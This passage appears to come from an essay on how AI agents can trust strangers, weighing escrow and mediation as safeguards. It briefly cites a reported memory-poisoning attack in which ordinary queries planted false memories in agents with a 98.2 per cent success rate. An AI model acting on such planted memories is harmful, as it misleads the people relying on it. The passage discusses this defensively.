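Escrow, like mediation, is weak when quality is hard to judge, because a third party can easily check whether a file has arrived but not whether the research in it is sound. Escrow also protects only the money it holds, and dealing with a stranger can expose an agent to larger losses. Hu and colleagues cite an attack that planted false memories in agents through ordinary queries and succeeded 98.2 per cent of the time. A refund would not undo that, so an agent that cannot safely read strangers' messages still has to refuse them.
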